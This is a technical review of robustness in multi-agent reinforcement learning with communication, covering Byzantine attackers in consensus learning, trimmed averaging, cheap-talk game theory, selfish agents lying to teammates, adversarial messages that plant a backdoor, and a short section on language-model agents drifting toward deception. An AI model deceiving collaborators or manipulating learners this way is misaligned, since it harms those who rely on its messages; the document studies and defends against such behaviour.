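The error $\delta^i_t$ measures how much better the step turned out for agent $i$ than its critic predicted, and $\beta_t$ is the step size. In the consensus update, the agent replaces its parameters with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours'. It then uses the critic to improve its policy. Information about rewards spreads through the parameters without any agent revealing its own.

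The convergence proof needs four main conditions:

- **Weights.** Each agent's weights $c_t(i,j)$ sum to one, and every weight above zero exceeds some fixed minimum.
- **Balance.** On average, the weights that the team gives to any one agent also sum to one.
- **Connectivity.** The network is connected on average. Links may fail at random, as long as the failures don't depend on the current rewards.
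- **Step sizes.** They add up to infinity but their squares don't, and the policy's step size shrinks faster than the critic's. For example, the critic could use $t^{-0.6}$ and the policy $t^{-1}$.

If the critics are also linear in a fixed set of features, all agents' parameters converge to those a single learner would reach with access to every reward. The policies converge to a point near a local optimum if the features describe the values well. The proof doesn't cover neural networks.

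Random link failures can therefore be harmless in the long run, but they may upset the balance condition. Suppose two agents each give weight one half to the other. Agent 1 receives every message, while agent 2 receives only a fraction $p$ and keeps its own parameters when a message is lost. The shared critic then weights the two rewards in the ratio $p$ to 1. With half the messages to agent 2 lost, agent 1's reward counts for one third of the objective and agent 2's for two thirds. Training still converges, but to a policy for the wrong objective. If messages are equally likely to be lost in both directions, the balance holds and the losses only slow learning.

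### One stubborn agent

In the two-agent example, agent 1's reward stops counting altogether if agent 2 receives nothing. The same can happen in a larger team. Suppose three honest agents hold the value 0 and a fourth always sends 10. All four are connected and give every value equal weight. After one round the honest agents hold 2.5, then 4.4, then 5.8. After $t$ rounds they hold

$$10\,(1-0.75^t),$$

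which is 9.4 after ten rounds and keeps approaching 10.

Honest agents also learn from their own rewards, which may pull them back. If each moves a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards 0 before every averaging round, their values settle at $10/(1+3\beta)$, which is 7.7 for $\beta=0.1$ and 9.7 for $\beta=0.01$. Convergence requires the step size $\beta$ to shrink towards zero, so this pull gradually weakens and the honest agents' values approach 10.

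*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves that this attack works on the full algorithm with linear critics. The attacker learns from its own reward in the usual way and sends its parameters to its neighbours, but doesn't average their parameters into its own. All the other agents' critics converge to the attacker's, and their policies then maximize the attacker's objective instead of the team's. Zhang and colleagues had listed robustness to malicious attacks among the advantages of their decentralised design.

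Figura and colleagues ran a test with neural networks in which five agents on a $6\times6$ grid each had to reach a target cell. All five learned to do so when there was no attacker. When there was an attacker, it was the only agent to reach its target in the final positions shown in the paper. The agents' estimate of the team's reward still converged, but more slowly.

The attacker doesn't need to send extreme numbers, because its parameters are those of an ordinary learner with a different reward. An agent with a broken receiver would behave the same way without intent to harm.

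### Trimming before averaging

One defence is to discard the highest and lowest values before averaging. In the four-agent example, each honest agent has the values 0, 0, 0 and 10. It drops the 10 and one of the zeros, so its average stays at 0.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, apply trimmed averaging to policy evaluation, where the agents follow fixed policies and only estimate how good those policies are. For each parameter separately, an agent discards the $q$ highest and $q$ lowest values from its neighbours, where $q$ is at least the number of Byzantine neighbours. It then averages the rest with its own value and adds its own learning step.

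A false value can survive the trimming only if it lies between honest ones. For example, if the honest neighbours hold 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a Byzantine neighbour sends 3.5, trimming with $q=1$ removes 1 and 4. The false 3.5 remains, but it is a weighted average of the honest values 1 and 4. Trimming therefore keeps each average within the range of the honest values, much as the median did for actions in the vote over message subsets.

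Trimming also discards information from honest agents, so the network needs many links. In a ring, each agent has two neighbours, so with $q=1$ it discards both their values and learns alone.

A network can have many more links and still fail. One example has two groups of five agents, with each agent linked to everyone else in its group and to one partner in the other group. One group holds 0, the other holds 10, and no agent is faulty. Each agent has four neighbours that agree with it and one that doesn't, so with $q=1$ it always discards its partner's value. The two groups never agree, even though disconnecting the network would require removing five agents.

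The relevant property is $r$-robustness. A network is $r$-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one contains an agent with at least $r$ neighbours outside its group. The example network is only 1-robust. The usual requirement for at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours per agent is $(2H+1)$-robustness, or 3-robustness for $H=1$. Even a fully connected network needs at least $4H+1$ agents to meet it, which means five for one attacker and nine for two. The four-agent team is too small to meet the requirement, but trimming still works there because its honest agents already agree.

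### What the convergence theorems promise

Wu and colleagues prove that honest agents reach consensus if the network has enough links and $q$ is less than a third of each agent's honest neighbours. An agent with one Byzantine neighbour therefore needs at least four honest ones. The consensus value lies within some distance of the correct one, and the lasting error from attacks and trimming is at most proportional to

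$$D\,\delta^2,\qquad D=\frac{N}{\min_n\,(N_n+B_n-2q_n+1)}-1 .$$

Here $N$ is the number of honest agents, and agent $n$ has $N_n$ honest and $B_n$ Byzantine neighbours. The quantity $\delta^2$ limits how much the honest agents' rewards differ. These are the values of $D$ for 20 honest agents that each have two Byzantine neighbours:

| Honest neighbours per agent | Discarded at each end, $q$ | $D$ |
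|---|---|---|
| 19 (fully connected) | 2 | 0.11 |
| 19 (fully connected) | 6 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 2 | 2.33 |

Discarding more values than necessary raises the limit ninefold, and having fewer links raises it 21-fold. Wu and colleagues also tested the method on a version of Cooperative Navigation with private rewards and report that it learned the value estimate despite Byzantine attacks.

If all honest agents have the same reward, $\delta$ is zero and the error disappears. But trimming is then most accurate when agents least need to hear from each other, because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, an agent that already receives the team's reward can estimate the team's value function by itself.

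No rule can remove this problem completely. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can always find the exact value of the honest agents' average reward when Byzantine agents may be present. An honest agent with an unusual reward can look the same as a Byzantine agent that invents one. In general, an algorithm can guarantee only a weighted average in which at least some honest agents count. With 20 honest agents and up to two Byzantine ones, it can guarantee a positive weight for at most 18 of the honest agents.

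### When every parameter is in range but the prediction is wrong

Trimming each parameter separately has another weakness, which Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) demonstrate with a small example in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Three honest agents visit states $s=0$ and $s=1$ equally often. Agent $i$ receives the reward $i-4s$, so the average reward is $2-4s$. The agents estimate it as $x+ys$, and the correct parameters are $x=2$ and $y=-4$. A Byzantine agent always sends $x=5$ and $y=-10$.

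If each agent discards the highest and lowest of the four values, it drops the false numbers but also an honest one each time. For $x$, the values from agents 2 and 3 remain, and for $y$, those from agents 1 and 2. Once the agents roughly agree, $x$ changes as if the reward were $2.5-4s$ and $y$ as if it were $1.5-4s$. The updates balance when

$$(2.5-x)+(-1.5-x-y)=0\qquad\text{and}\qquad -2.5-x-y=0,$$

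so $x=3.5$ and $y=-6$. The predicted reward in state 0 is 3.5, which is more than any honest agent receives there. In the simulation by Figura and colleagues, the estimate also rose above the highest honest reward of 3.

Their remedy uses the fact that all agents have the same features. An honest learning step can only move the parameters along the current feature vector $\phi_t$, so a single number describes it. The receiver recovers that number by projection:

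$$\epsilon^{ij}_t=\frac{\phi_t^{\top}(\tilde v^j_t-v^i_t)}{\alpha_t\lVert\phi_t\rVert^2},$$

where $\tilde v^j_t$ contains the parameters that agent $j$ sent, $v^i_t$ the receiver's own and $\alpha_t$ the step size. The receiver trims and averages these numbers, then takes one step along $\phi_t$. A Byzantine agent can send any list of parameters, but only this one number affects the receiver.

In the example, the same attack now leads to $x=2.5$ and $y=-5$. The predictions are still wrong, at 2.5 and −2.5 instead of 2 and −2, but they lie within the range of the honest agents' rewards.

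Figura and colleagues prove that the honest agents' estimates converge to a common, bounded value if each has at most $H$ Byzantine neighbours and the network is $(2H+1)$-robust. The honest agents' policies converge to within a bounded distance of a local optimum, assuming that the attackers' policies eventually settle. However, the bound may be large, and the policy is optimised for whatever the attackers do, so if an attacker blocks a doorway, the honest agents learn to act with it blocked.

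These proofs again require linear critics. Only experiments support the version with neural networks. *Fully-Decentralized MADDPG with Networked Agents* (2025) uses a softer form of consensus for neural-network agents. Instead of averaging with its neighbours, each agent is penalised for differing from them. The penalty lets agents balance their own learning against agreement, but it isn't designed to stop attackers.

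According to Figura and colleagues, even when agents only have to average fixed lists of numbers, exact protection requires the number of reliable agents to grow with the number of Byzantine agents multiplied by the length of the list. Neural networks have thousands of parameters or more, so practical methods limit the error rather than eliminate it.

### POTIE: learning while links fail

Agents can also learn centrally while the messages their policies use are faulty. Wojtala, Stefańczyk and colleagues tested this with POTIE in *Communication-Enhanced Tutoring for Efficient Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. POTIE's agents share the internal states of their recurrent networks, which summarise what they have seen in the episode. A transformer, a network built from layers of attention, combines these states before each agent chooses an action. QMIX trains all the weights centrally,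 so a failed link affects the agents' inputs but doesn't corrupt the exchange of parameters.

Wojtala and colleagues report strong performance on StarCraft maps with up to 60% of links lost, based on five training runs and shown only as graphs. They didn't adapt the learning algorithm or give it information about which links were down. At each step, each link between two agents had a 10% chance of having its state (working or failed) redrawn at random, and otherwise stayed as it was. At a 60% loss rate, losses therefore came in long bursts, with outages averaging 25 steps and working periods about 17.

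A team that loses 60% of its links can lose less than 60% of its information. In a team of ten, an agent loses contact with all nine teammates only about 1% of the time, because links fail independently of each other. The transformer can also relay information. On the hardest maps it has three layers, and if the same links are down in each layer, one agent's information can still reach another through a third agent. The information arrives directly or through one intermediary about 85% of the time with ten agents, and about 64% with five. A real radio network would need several rounds of messages per step to do the same.

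The value of the messages also varies by map. Without disruption, POTIE won 84.8% of battles on a map with six units against eight, while QMIX without messages won 18.1%. On a map with ten units against eleven, they won 34.8% and 24.5%, so losing every message there might lower a team's win rate by only about ten percentage points. Without exact results under disruption, we can't calculate how much of the benefit remained.

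The "tutoring" in the paper's title removes the need for a channel after training. While the POTIE agents learn with messages, a second set of agents learns to imitate their actions from local observations alone. In a three-corridor version of Hallway, the second set succeeded 80.4% of the time without messages, compared with 96.1% for POTIE and 9.7% for QMIX. The agents may have learned to wait beside the goal and enter at a fixed step.

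### Bandits with imperfect communication

In a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit, researchers can work out how much reward each fault makes agents lose. An agent repeatedly chooses among options called arms, each with an unknown average reward, and its choices don't change the environment. Regret is the reward it loses compared with always choosing the best arm. Cooperating agents tell each other which arms they tried and what rewards they received.

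*One More Step Towards Reality* (2021) studies such agents when communication is imperfect. One step of its analysis shows how missing messages enter the mathematics. Let $Y$ be the sum of the random errors in the $n$ rewards that an agent learns about in one round for a given arm. Then, for any positive $\lambda$,

$$\mathbb E\big[e^{\lambda Y}\big]\le\exp\!\Big(\frac{\lambda^2\sigma^2}{2}\,n\Big),$$

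where $\sigma$ measures how noisy the rewards are. A lost message lowers $n$ but doesn't bias the errors in the rewards that do arrive. A standard argument then limits the chance that an average of $n$ rewards is too high by $a$ or more to $\exp(-na^2/2\sigma^2)$, and the same limit applies to averages that are too low.

Suppose ten agents compare two arms whose average rewards differ by 0.2, with $\sigma=1$. In each turn, every agent tries both arms once and reports the results. To pick the better arm with at least 98% probability, an agent needs 922 results from each arm. Every try of the worse arm adds 0.2 to its regret:

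| Channel | Turns needed | Regret per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 93 | 18.6 |
| Half the messages lost | 168 | 33.6 |
| Messages 20 turns late | 111 | 22.2 |
| No messages | 922 | 184.4 |

Losing messages multiplies the time the agents take to learn, while a fixed delay only adds to it. The result for loss uses the average number of messages received. When half the messages are lost, the agents still keep 91% of the benefit of communication.

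Corrupted messages can cause losses that grow without limit. If one agent adds 3 to every reward it reports from the worse arm, that arm's average rises by 0.3 and it appears 0.1 better than the other arm. More data doesn't help, because the false reports keep arriving at the same rate. The other agents choose the wrong arm and lose 0.2 per round for as long as this continues.

Trimming works better here than for critics with private rewards. An agent can average each sender's reports separately and discard the highest and lowest averages. All the honest agents sample the same two arms, so their averages approach the same values and trimming causes no lasting error. Each agent could have found the better arm without messages, but it would have taken about ten times as many turns.

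## Messages between agents with different goals

A false message can also come from an agent pursuing its own reward. As with a broken sensor, the message arrives exactly as sent. Unlike an outsider attacking a cooperative team, this sender lies only when doing so increases its reward, so its reports can be reliable on some matters and false on others. The receiver can also learn to ignore the messages, after which lying no longer benefits the sender.

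### Cheap talk

Economists study messages between agents with different goals as cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) defines as non-binding communication that does not directly affect payoffs and that nobody can force to be truthful. Cheap talk always has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which messages contain no information and the receiver ignores them. This is an equilibrium because neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

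Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a sender can communicate when its goals differ from the receiver's. In the standard example, the sender sees a number $x$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the receiver sees only the sender's message and picks an action $y$. The receiver loses $(y-x)^2$ and the sender loses $(y-x-b)^2$. The bias $b$ measures the conflict, because the sender always wants an action $b$ higher than the receiver does.

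If the receiver believed exact reports, the sender would report $x+b$ instead of $x$. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals contains $x$. (Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired part of the proof in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, but the theorem stands.) The receiver responds with the middle of that interval. At a boundary $a_i$ between two intervals, the sender must find the two responses equally good, which gives

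$$a_{i+1}-a_i=(a_i-a_{i-1})+4b .$$

Each interval is $4b$ longer than the one below it, so $N$ intervals fit only if $2N(N-1)b<1$.

| Bias $b$ | Most intervals possible | Reduction in the receiver's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 100% |
| 0.02 | 5 | 92% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0% |

At a bias of 0.1, the sender can credibly report only whether $x$ is above or below 0.3, even over a wider channel. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that agents with partly conflicting rewards can't use the extra capacity in equilibrium, so a coarse learned protocol is the correct result rather than a training failure.

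### A scout with its own reward

In the earlier single-scout game, the target is equally likely to be on the left or right, and the receiver earns 1 for choosing the correct side, 0 for the wrong side and 0.7 for waiting. In one version with different goals, the scout earns the receiver's reward plus a bonus whenever the receiver goes left. In the version with opposed goals, the scout earns the negative of the receiver's reward.

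| Scout's interests | What the scout reports | What the receiver does | Receiver's return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned (no bonus) | the truth | follows | 1 |
| Bonus of 0.5 | the truth | follows | 1 |
| Bonus of 1.3 | "left" in 3/7 of cases where the target is on the right, otherwise the truth | follows "right" always, "left" half the time | 0.786 |
| Opposed | nothing informative | waits | 0.7 |

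A bonus of 0.5 doesn't lead the scout to lie. When the target is on the right, telling the truth earns it 1, while lying would earn it only 0.5.

With a bonus of 1.3, a lie that the receiver believes earns the scout more than the truth. But if the scout always said "left", the receiver would ignore the report and wait. In the informative equilibrium, a report of "left" is true with probability $1/(1+3/7)=0.7$, so the receiver does equally well by following it or waiting. Because the receiver follows it only half the time, a lie earns the scout $0.5\times1.3+0.5\times0.7=1$, the same as the truth.

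According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, every equilibrium of a zero-sum game, where the agents' goals are directly opposed, gives the same payoffs as babbling. Even reliably false reports would help the receiver, which could act on the opposite. *When Less is More* (2025) studies a similar conflict in which the sender reports a coin toss and gains only if the receiver guesses wrong.

The scout with the bonus of 1.3 is also worse off because of its own incentive to lie. It earns 1.25 on average in equilibrium, but would earn 1.65 if it could commit to telling the truth. *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (2026) models this kind of commitment with a sender that fixes the probability of telling the receiver its best action.

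Repeated play can have the same effect. Suppose the receiver discovers a lie when it reaches the empty left side, and ignores the scout from then on. A lie gains the scout 0.3 once and loses it 0.95 in every later round, so the scout has no incentive to lie if the discount factor is at least 0.24.

### Learners that don't settle

Learning agents may not reach any of these equilibria. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game with a Q-learner, which keeps a table of estimated rewards for each message in each state. The receiver always knows the sender's current policy and responds optimally.

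When interests were aligned, the messages provided at least 98% of the possible benefit in every simulation with 21 states, even if the sender began by babbling. The benefit never reached 100%, partly because the sender keeps trying random messages. If the sender tells the truth 90% of the time and sends a random message otherwise, a receiver that gets "0.9" should choose 0.86, because some of those reports are random. The sender can then learn to exaggerate to offset the receiver's adjustment.

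Calvano and colleagues prove that no stable outcome exists when the sender is biased. In their simulations, the sender used one message for all high states and kept inflating its reports of lower ones. The receiver kept reinterpreting these reports, and both sides earned more than in the best equilibrium. These gains depend on the receiver keeping up with the sender. A slower receiver might act on outdated meanings, though Calvano and colleagues cite simulations by Condorelli and Furlan in which both sides learned and still exchanged substantial information.

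Noukhovitch and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Communication under Competition*, varied the conflict between a sender and a receiver by changing the angle between their target points on a circle. Their goals were the same at 0° and opposite at 180°. Communication decreased as the angle grew and was negligible from about 120°. If each agent's loss is the distance between its target and the point the receiver chooses, an uninformed receiver leaves both agents 90° off on average. A fully informed receiver chooses its own target, which leaves the sender off by the whole angle, so full honesty benefits the sender only below 90°. Any information that still passes above 90° may come from manipulation, which Noukhovitch and colleagues distinguish from communication because only one side benefits.

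They also re-examined a negotiation game from *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018), where cheap talk had helped agents that shared a reward. When the agents had separate rewards, the dominant one learned to hide its messages.

### A selfish agent in a trained team

Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put a self-interested agent into a team that already trusted its members' messages. The experiment had three stages:

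1. A cooperative team trained together. Each agent encoded its observation and shared it with agents in range through a graph neural network, which combines messages along the links between agents.
2. A self-interested agent replaced one member and learned to maximize its own reward, while the team's policies stayed fixed.
3. The team resumed training with the self-interested agent present.

The shared network gave the selfish agent a powerful way to learn. Its weights $\theta^n$ followed the gradient

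$$g^n=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_j\nabla_{\theta^n}\log\pi^j(a^j\mid z)\,A^n(s)\Big],$$

where $z$ contains all the agents' observations and $A^n$ measures how much better than expected a step turned out for the selfish agent. The sum includes its teammates' actions $a^j$, which depend on its messages. Training could therefore adjust the messages directly to make teammates act in its favour, using their networks to calculate how.

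In the coverage task, six agents earned a point for each cell they were the first to visit. In path planning, 16 agents had to reach assigned cells without blocking each other. These are average returns per agent:

| | Coverage: team | Selfish agent | Path planning: team | Selfish agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative team, messages | 67.1 | – | 29.1 | – |
| Cooperative team, no messages | 63.2 | – | 22.4 | – |
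| Selfish agent can't send messages | 58.6 | 45.5 | 28.0 | 17.8 |
| Selfish agent can send messages | 45.6 | 103.7 | 8.9 | 37.7 |
| Same, after the team retrained | 60.8 | 32.9 | 27.1 | 5.6 |

Being able to send messages raised the selfish agent's return by 128% in coverage and 112% in path planning. In coverage, its lies mostly transferred reward from its teammates to itself, as it gained 58 points and the five teammates lost 65 in total. In path planning, it gained 20 points while its 15 teammates lost about 287 in total.

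Blumenkamp and Prorok trained a network to reconstruct cooperative agents' observations from their messages. When given the selfish agent's messages, the network produced a false map of visited cells or a false goal. The teammates had learned to interpret the same cooperative code, so they were probably misled in a similar way. When the selfish agent had a separate area to cover, its messages did not affect any agent's return. It was not competing with its teammates for the same cells, so it gained nothing by misleading them.

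Retraining brought the team within two points of its original level in path planning but left it six points below in coverage, although Blumenkamp and Prorok conclude that it neutralised the lies and restored the original level. The selfish agent could not adapt to the retrained team, because they left training both sides together to future work. The result is therefore little evidence of how well retraining would work against a liar that keeps adapting.

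### When a learner can't simply ignore messages

A neural network may be unable to learn to ignore its messages, so being free to ignore them may not keep a receiver safe in the long run. *Adversarial Cheap Talk* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) lets an adversary append a message $f(s)$ to each observation a single learner receives. The learner still sees the true state $s$, and the message does not directly affect its rewards or the next state. The rule $f$ stays fixed while the learner trains, so a policy that ignores the message can do as well as any other.

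The adversary can't affect how well a learner does if it stores a separate entry for each combination of state and message and its initial policy doesn't depend on the message. Such a learner only ever sees the message $f(s)$ in state $s$, so changing $f$ changes which entries it uses but not what it learns. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so an update for one state also changes the policy in others. The adversary can choose messages that make this interference worse.

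The adversary finds such messages by letting learners complete their training, then adjusting $f$ to lower the reward learners earn during training. In a pole-balancing task, this search took more than eight million learners. New learners that received the resulting messages did far worse than those that received random messages or zeros. Messages chosen to help the learners made learning faster. Lu and colleagues also trained an adversary to plant a backdoor during learning. Afterwards, its messages could steer a robot arm to a point the adversary chose, almost as well as if it controlled the arm directly.

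A simpler adversary that adjusted its messages while the learner trained was less effective, and the learner eventually ignored it. The stronger attack requires many simulated copies of the learner, and the experiments used only small tasks. Lu and colleagues recommend removing inputs that an adversary might control before training begins. This is easy for inputs known to be useless, but removing a competitor's partly honest reports also removes useful information.

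### Recent experiments on deception

Several experiments use language models, which can reuse deceptive strategies from their training text. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents repeatedly bid against each other and refined their strategies by reflecting on past rounds. They drifted towards deception even where honest strategies could still succeed. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) studied agents playing Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors try to avoid exposure. It attributes their deceptive language to a conflict between training pressures to be factual and to complete the task, rather than to deliberate manipulation. Neither result shows that agents that learn a message code from scratch would behave the same way.

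An agent can also deceive without sending messages. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies opponents that predict a player's next action by counting its past ones. The player can build up a false expectation and then switch. Against one standard learning rule, finding even a near-optimal deception is computationally hard in general, but a player may still gain from a worse one. Ignoring messages does not protect the opponent, because it learns from the player's actions.

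### What counts as robust

Losing the benefit of communication is a failure for a team with a shared reward, but it can be the right outcome between competitors. In the opposed scout game, the receiver plays optimally and retains none of the benefit of honest reports. With the bonus of 1.3, it retains 29%, the most that any equilibrium allows. If the receiver instead trusted every report, the scout would always say "left" and the receiver would earn 0.5, less than the 0.7 it gets by waiting.

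A better standard is that a receiver should never do worse than it would without messages and should gain as much as the sender's incentives allow. The second requirement is hard to measure outside small games. Nobody knows the best equilibrium in a task like coverage, and learners may do better than any equilibrium, as Calvano and colleagues found.

Tests should also report each agent's return separately. In Blumenkamp and Prorok's coverage task, letting the selfish agent send messages lowered the total return of all six agents by only 2%, but the return of each of the other five fell by 22%.

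### Lost messages between competitors

Channel noise can even help agents with conflicting goals. In *Noisy Talk*, Board, Blume and Kawamura (2007) added random errors to Crawford and Sobel's game and found that a small amount can make the agents better off at almost every level of bias.

Lost messages can have the same effect. Suppose the bias is 0.3, which is too large for any communication on a perfect channel. The sender either sends one fixed signal, meaning "high", or stays silent, and the channel loses 10% of signals. In one equilibrium, the sender signals whenever $x$ is above about 0.12. The receiver chooses 0.56 if the signal arrives and 0.27 if it doesn't, which reduces its mean squared error by 16% compared with no communication. The sender's expected loss falls by the same absolute amount.

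This works because lost signals make silence ambiguous. On a perfect channel, silence would mean that $x$ was low, and the receiver would choose an action near zero. The sender wants an action 0.3 above $x$, so it would rather signal "high" even when $x$ is low. With losses, the receiver responds to silence with a more moderate action that the sender can accept.

In the example, repeating each signal until it got through would eliminate the losses, but the agents would then have a perfect channel, on which they can't communicate at all. Noise can also do harm. *Nash Codes for Noisy Channels* (2012) notes that it may prevent the players from reaching common knowledge of the state. Almost all of this work is game theory, and few studies test learning agents that have conflicting rewards and an unreliable channel.

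## What the tests measure and what they miss

Suppose agents without messages earn 40 points on a task. Team A earns 90 on a clean channel and 70 under attack, a fall of 22%. Team B earns 45 and 43, a fall of 4%. Team C has learned to ignore its messages and earns 40 in both cases. By percentage fall, C looks the most robust and A the least, although A earns the most with or without an attack.

Comparing each team with a no-communication baseline shows that team C's messages add nothing. The comparison doesn't distinguish A from B, because both keep 60% of the benefit of communication. To see that A is better, a reader also needs each team's returns with undisturbed communication.

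### Severity, attackers and training runs

A test at a single fault level can also mislead, because the better team at one level may be the worse team at another. Suppose one team wins 90% of its games under light message loss and 30% under heavy loss, while a rival wins 80% and 65%. The rival wins more games overall only if more than about 22% of them have heavy loss. Bansal and Gangwani therefore set several severity levels for each of six faults: latency, packet loss, bandwidth collapse, asynchronous updates, stale memory and conflicting sensor evidence. This gives a curve of performance against severity for each fault, which an engineer can compare with the conditions expected in use.

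If an attack does little damage, the defence may be good or the attacker may be weak. To find out, an experimenter can run the same attacker against an undefended team, then keep training it against the defended team until the damage stops growing. The result also depends on the type of attack. A gradient attack uses the effect of tiny message changes on the receiver's output to choose how to alter the message. A majority vote usually gives exactly the same action after such a change, so the gradient is zero and can't guide the attack, even if a larger change would swing the vote.

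Yu and colleagues had a related problem when they compared their reliability weights (ADMAC) with the voting defence, Ablated Message Ensemble (AME). One of their attack objectives was to make the best action less likely, and the other was to change the action probabilities as much as possible. The second doesn't apply to AME, so they left it out of their main comparison.

A defence also needs tests on faults not used in training. Yu and colleagues tested on new attacks, but all their attacks either use random values or target the receiver's next action, so the tests don't cover an attacker that plans several steps ahead. Gao and colleagues instead varied severity, testing navigation agents on levels of delay not used in training.

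The number of training runs limits how small a difference a test can detect. Suppose success rates are around 50% and vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of five runs, each tested on 500 episodes, then has a standard error of about 4.6 points. Unlimited test episodes would lower this only to 4.5, while 20 training runs would lower it to 2.3. With five runs per method, a difference between two methods would have to be about 15 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Many gaps between published defences are smaller than that.

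### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

Three of the main papers on tampered messages used these conditions:

| | Xue and colleagues | Sun and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | 3 to 20 | 9 or 10 | 5 |
| Messages the attacker alters | those sent by one or two captured agents | one to three of those one victim receives | each message, with a fixed probability |
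| Score | team return or success rate | the victim's own reward | steps until the whole team finishes |
| Strongest attacker | learns by trial and error, then retrains against the filter | learns by trial and error against the victim | follows gradients, with no training |
| Training runs | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The tests measure attack strength in different ways, and the figures can't be converted into each other. In a team of nine, which sends 72 messages per step in total, an attacker that alters two of the eight messages reaching one agent controls a quarter of that agent's input but less than 3% of the team's messages. An attack probability of 0.3 alters about 30% of the messages to all agents. In the tests by Xue and colleagues, a captured agent's false message can reach the whole team. Their tests with two captured agents assume that the two can't coordinate their false messages, whereas Sun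 and colleagues allow for attackers that work together.

The tests vary as much in their scores as in their attacks. If a victim's reward falls from 10 to 2 while its eight teammates still earn 10 each, the victim's reward has fallen by 80% but the team's average by only 9%. Averaging the number of steps per episode can hide failures, because an episode ends at a time limit even if the team hasn't finished. With a limit of 40 steps, a team that finishes in 10 steps three times out of four and otherwise fails averages 17.5 steps, about the same as a team that always finishes in 17 or 18.

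Tasks with the same name can differ too, as the two versions of Food Collector do.

Rerunning a rival method under one's own conditions removes some of these differences but can change the method. Sun and colleagues trained AME mainly with PPO and used fixed message formats in their main tasks. Yu and colleagues retrained it with a version of REINFORCE, an older learning algorithm, and used learned messages in two of their three tasks. AME's poor performance without attacks in their tests could therefore come partly from the training, as well as from voting, which handles information held by only one agent poorly.

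*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* notes that most earlier work on lossy communication is limited to specific scenarios, and the survey *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls for standardised benchmarks. A shared benchmark could test the original trained policies, so researchers would not have to reimplement each other's methods. The code that Li and colleagues released with their study of robustness and resilience already allows this for other kinds of disturbance. To be tested, a policy needs only three functions, which load its weights, reset its memory and return its action probabilities.

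### What 82,620 experiments cover

Li and colleagues count 82,620 experiments by multiplying 5 training runs, 18 tasks, 34 variants of the training settings and 27 test conditions. By that count, they trained 3,060 teams and tested each one 27 times: once without a disturbance, 13 times during one and 13 times after one. The work took about 230,000 GPU hours.

The tasks include robot hands that pass objects to each other, groups of drones, traffic control and voltage control in power grids. The 13 disturbances are:

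- **Observations (six):** random noise, a gradient attack or a trained attacker, each applied weakly to all agents or more strongly to one.
- **Actions (six):** random actions, actions chosen to look worst at that step, or a trained attacker's actions, again applied to all agents or to one.
- **Environment (one):** the worst result from 50 random changes to settings such as speeds, obstacle sizes or electricity demand.

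Teams that did better without disturbances also tended to do better under mild ones, but this relationship weakened as the disturbances grew stronger. Li and colleagues conclude that improving cooperation also improves robustness to mild disturbances. The result arises partly because they define robustness as the return under a disturbance. If a disturbance has almost no effect, the return under it is nearly the same as the return without it, so the two must be correlated.

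Li and colleagues measured how closely results under the 13 disturbances were correlated, and concluded that robustness transfers poorly. They call disturbances to observations, actions and the environment "uncorrelated", but their test shows only that results were less correlated between these groups than within them, not that the correlation between groups was zero.

They draw the same conclusion about disturbances to one agent and to all agents, but on weaker evidence. Twelve types of disturbance form 66 pairs, but the reported statistics imply 144 data points, which is the number one would get by counting every pair twice and also comparing each type with itself. With only 66 data points, the difference would probably not be statistically significant. The disturbances to single agents were also twice as strong, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of strength from the effect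 of the number of agents disturbed.

Agents in the traffic tasks exchange messages with their neighbours, but none of the disturbances alters only the messages. The study therefore can't show how well robustness to lost messages predicts robustness to late or forged ones. Still, if robustness to noisy observations doesn't carry over to noisy actions, a message defence needs a separate test for each fault it is supposed to handle.

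### How much ordinary training choices matter

In 9 of the 18 tasks, training settings such as the learning rate affected performance more than the choice among three learning algorithms. Li and colleagues report that choosing the best settings for each task raised clean performance by 53% on average, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. When they applied the settings to ERNIE, an existing method for training robust agents, its robustness rose by 66%. Researchers who tune their own defence but leave its rivals at default settings could easily mistake the effect of tuning for the effect of the defence.

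Some simple settings usually helped, such as giving the critic a higher learning rate than the actor and using Leaky ReLU, a slight variation on a standard network component. Sharing one network among all agents often did harm, except when the agents had similar roles, as in traffic control. Li and colleagues suggest that a shared policy makes the whole team easier to attack. The agents tested by Sun and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues shared networks, so those measurements may not apply to teams with separate policies.

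The reported improvements are probably too large, because Li and colleagues chose the best settings using the same measures that they report. Their "early stopping" has the same problem, because it saves the version of a team with the highest combined score for clean performance, robustness and resilience during training. If ten versions were equally good, but each measured score had a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest-scoring version would appear 7.7 points better than it is, on average.

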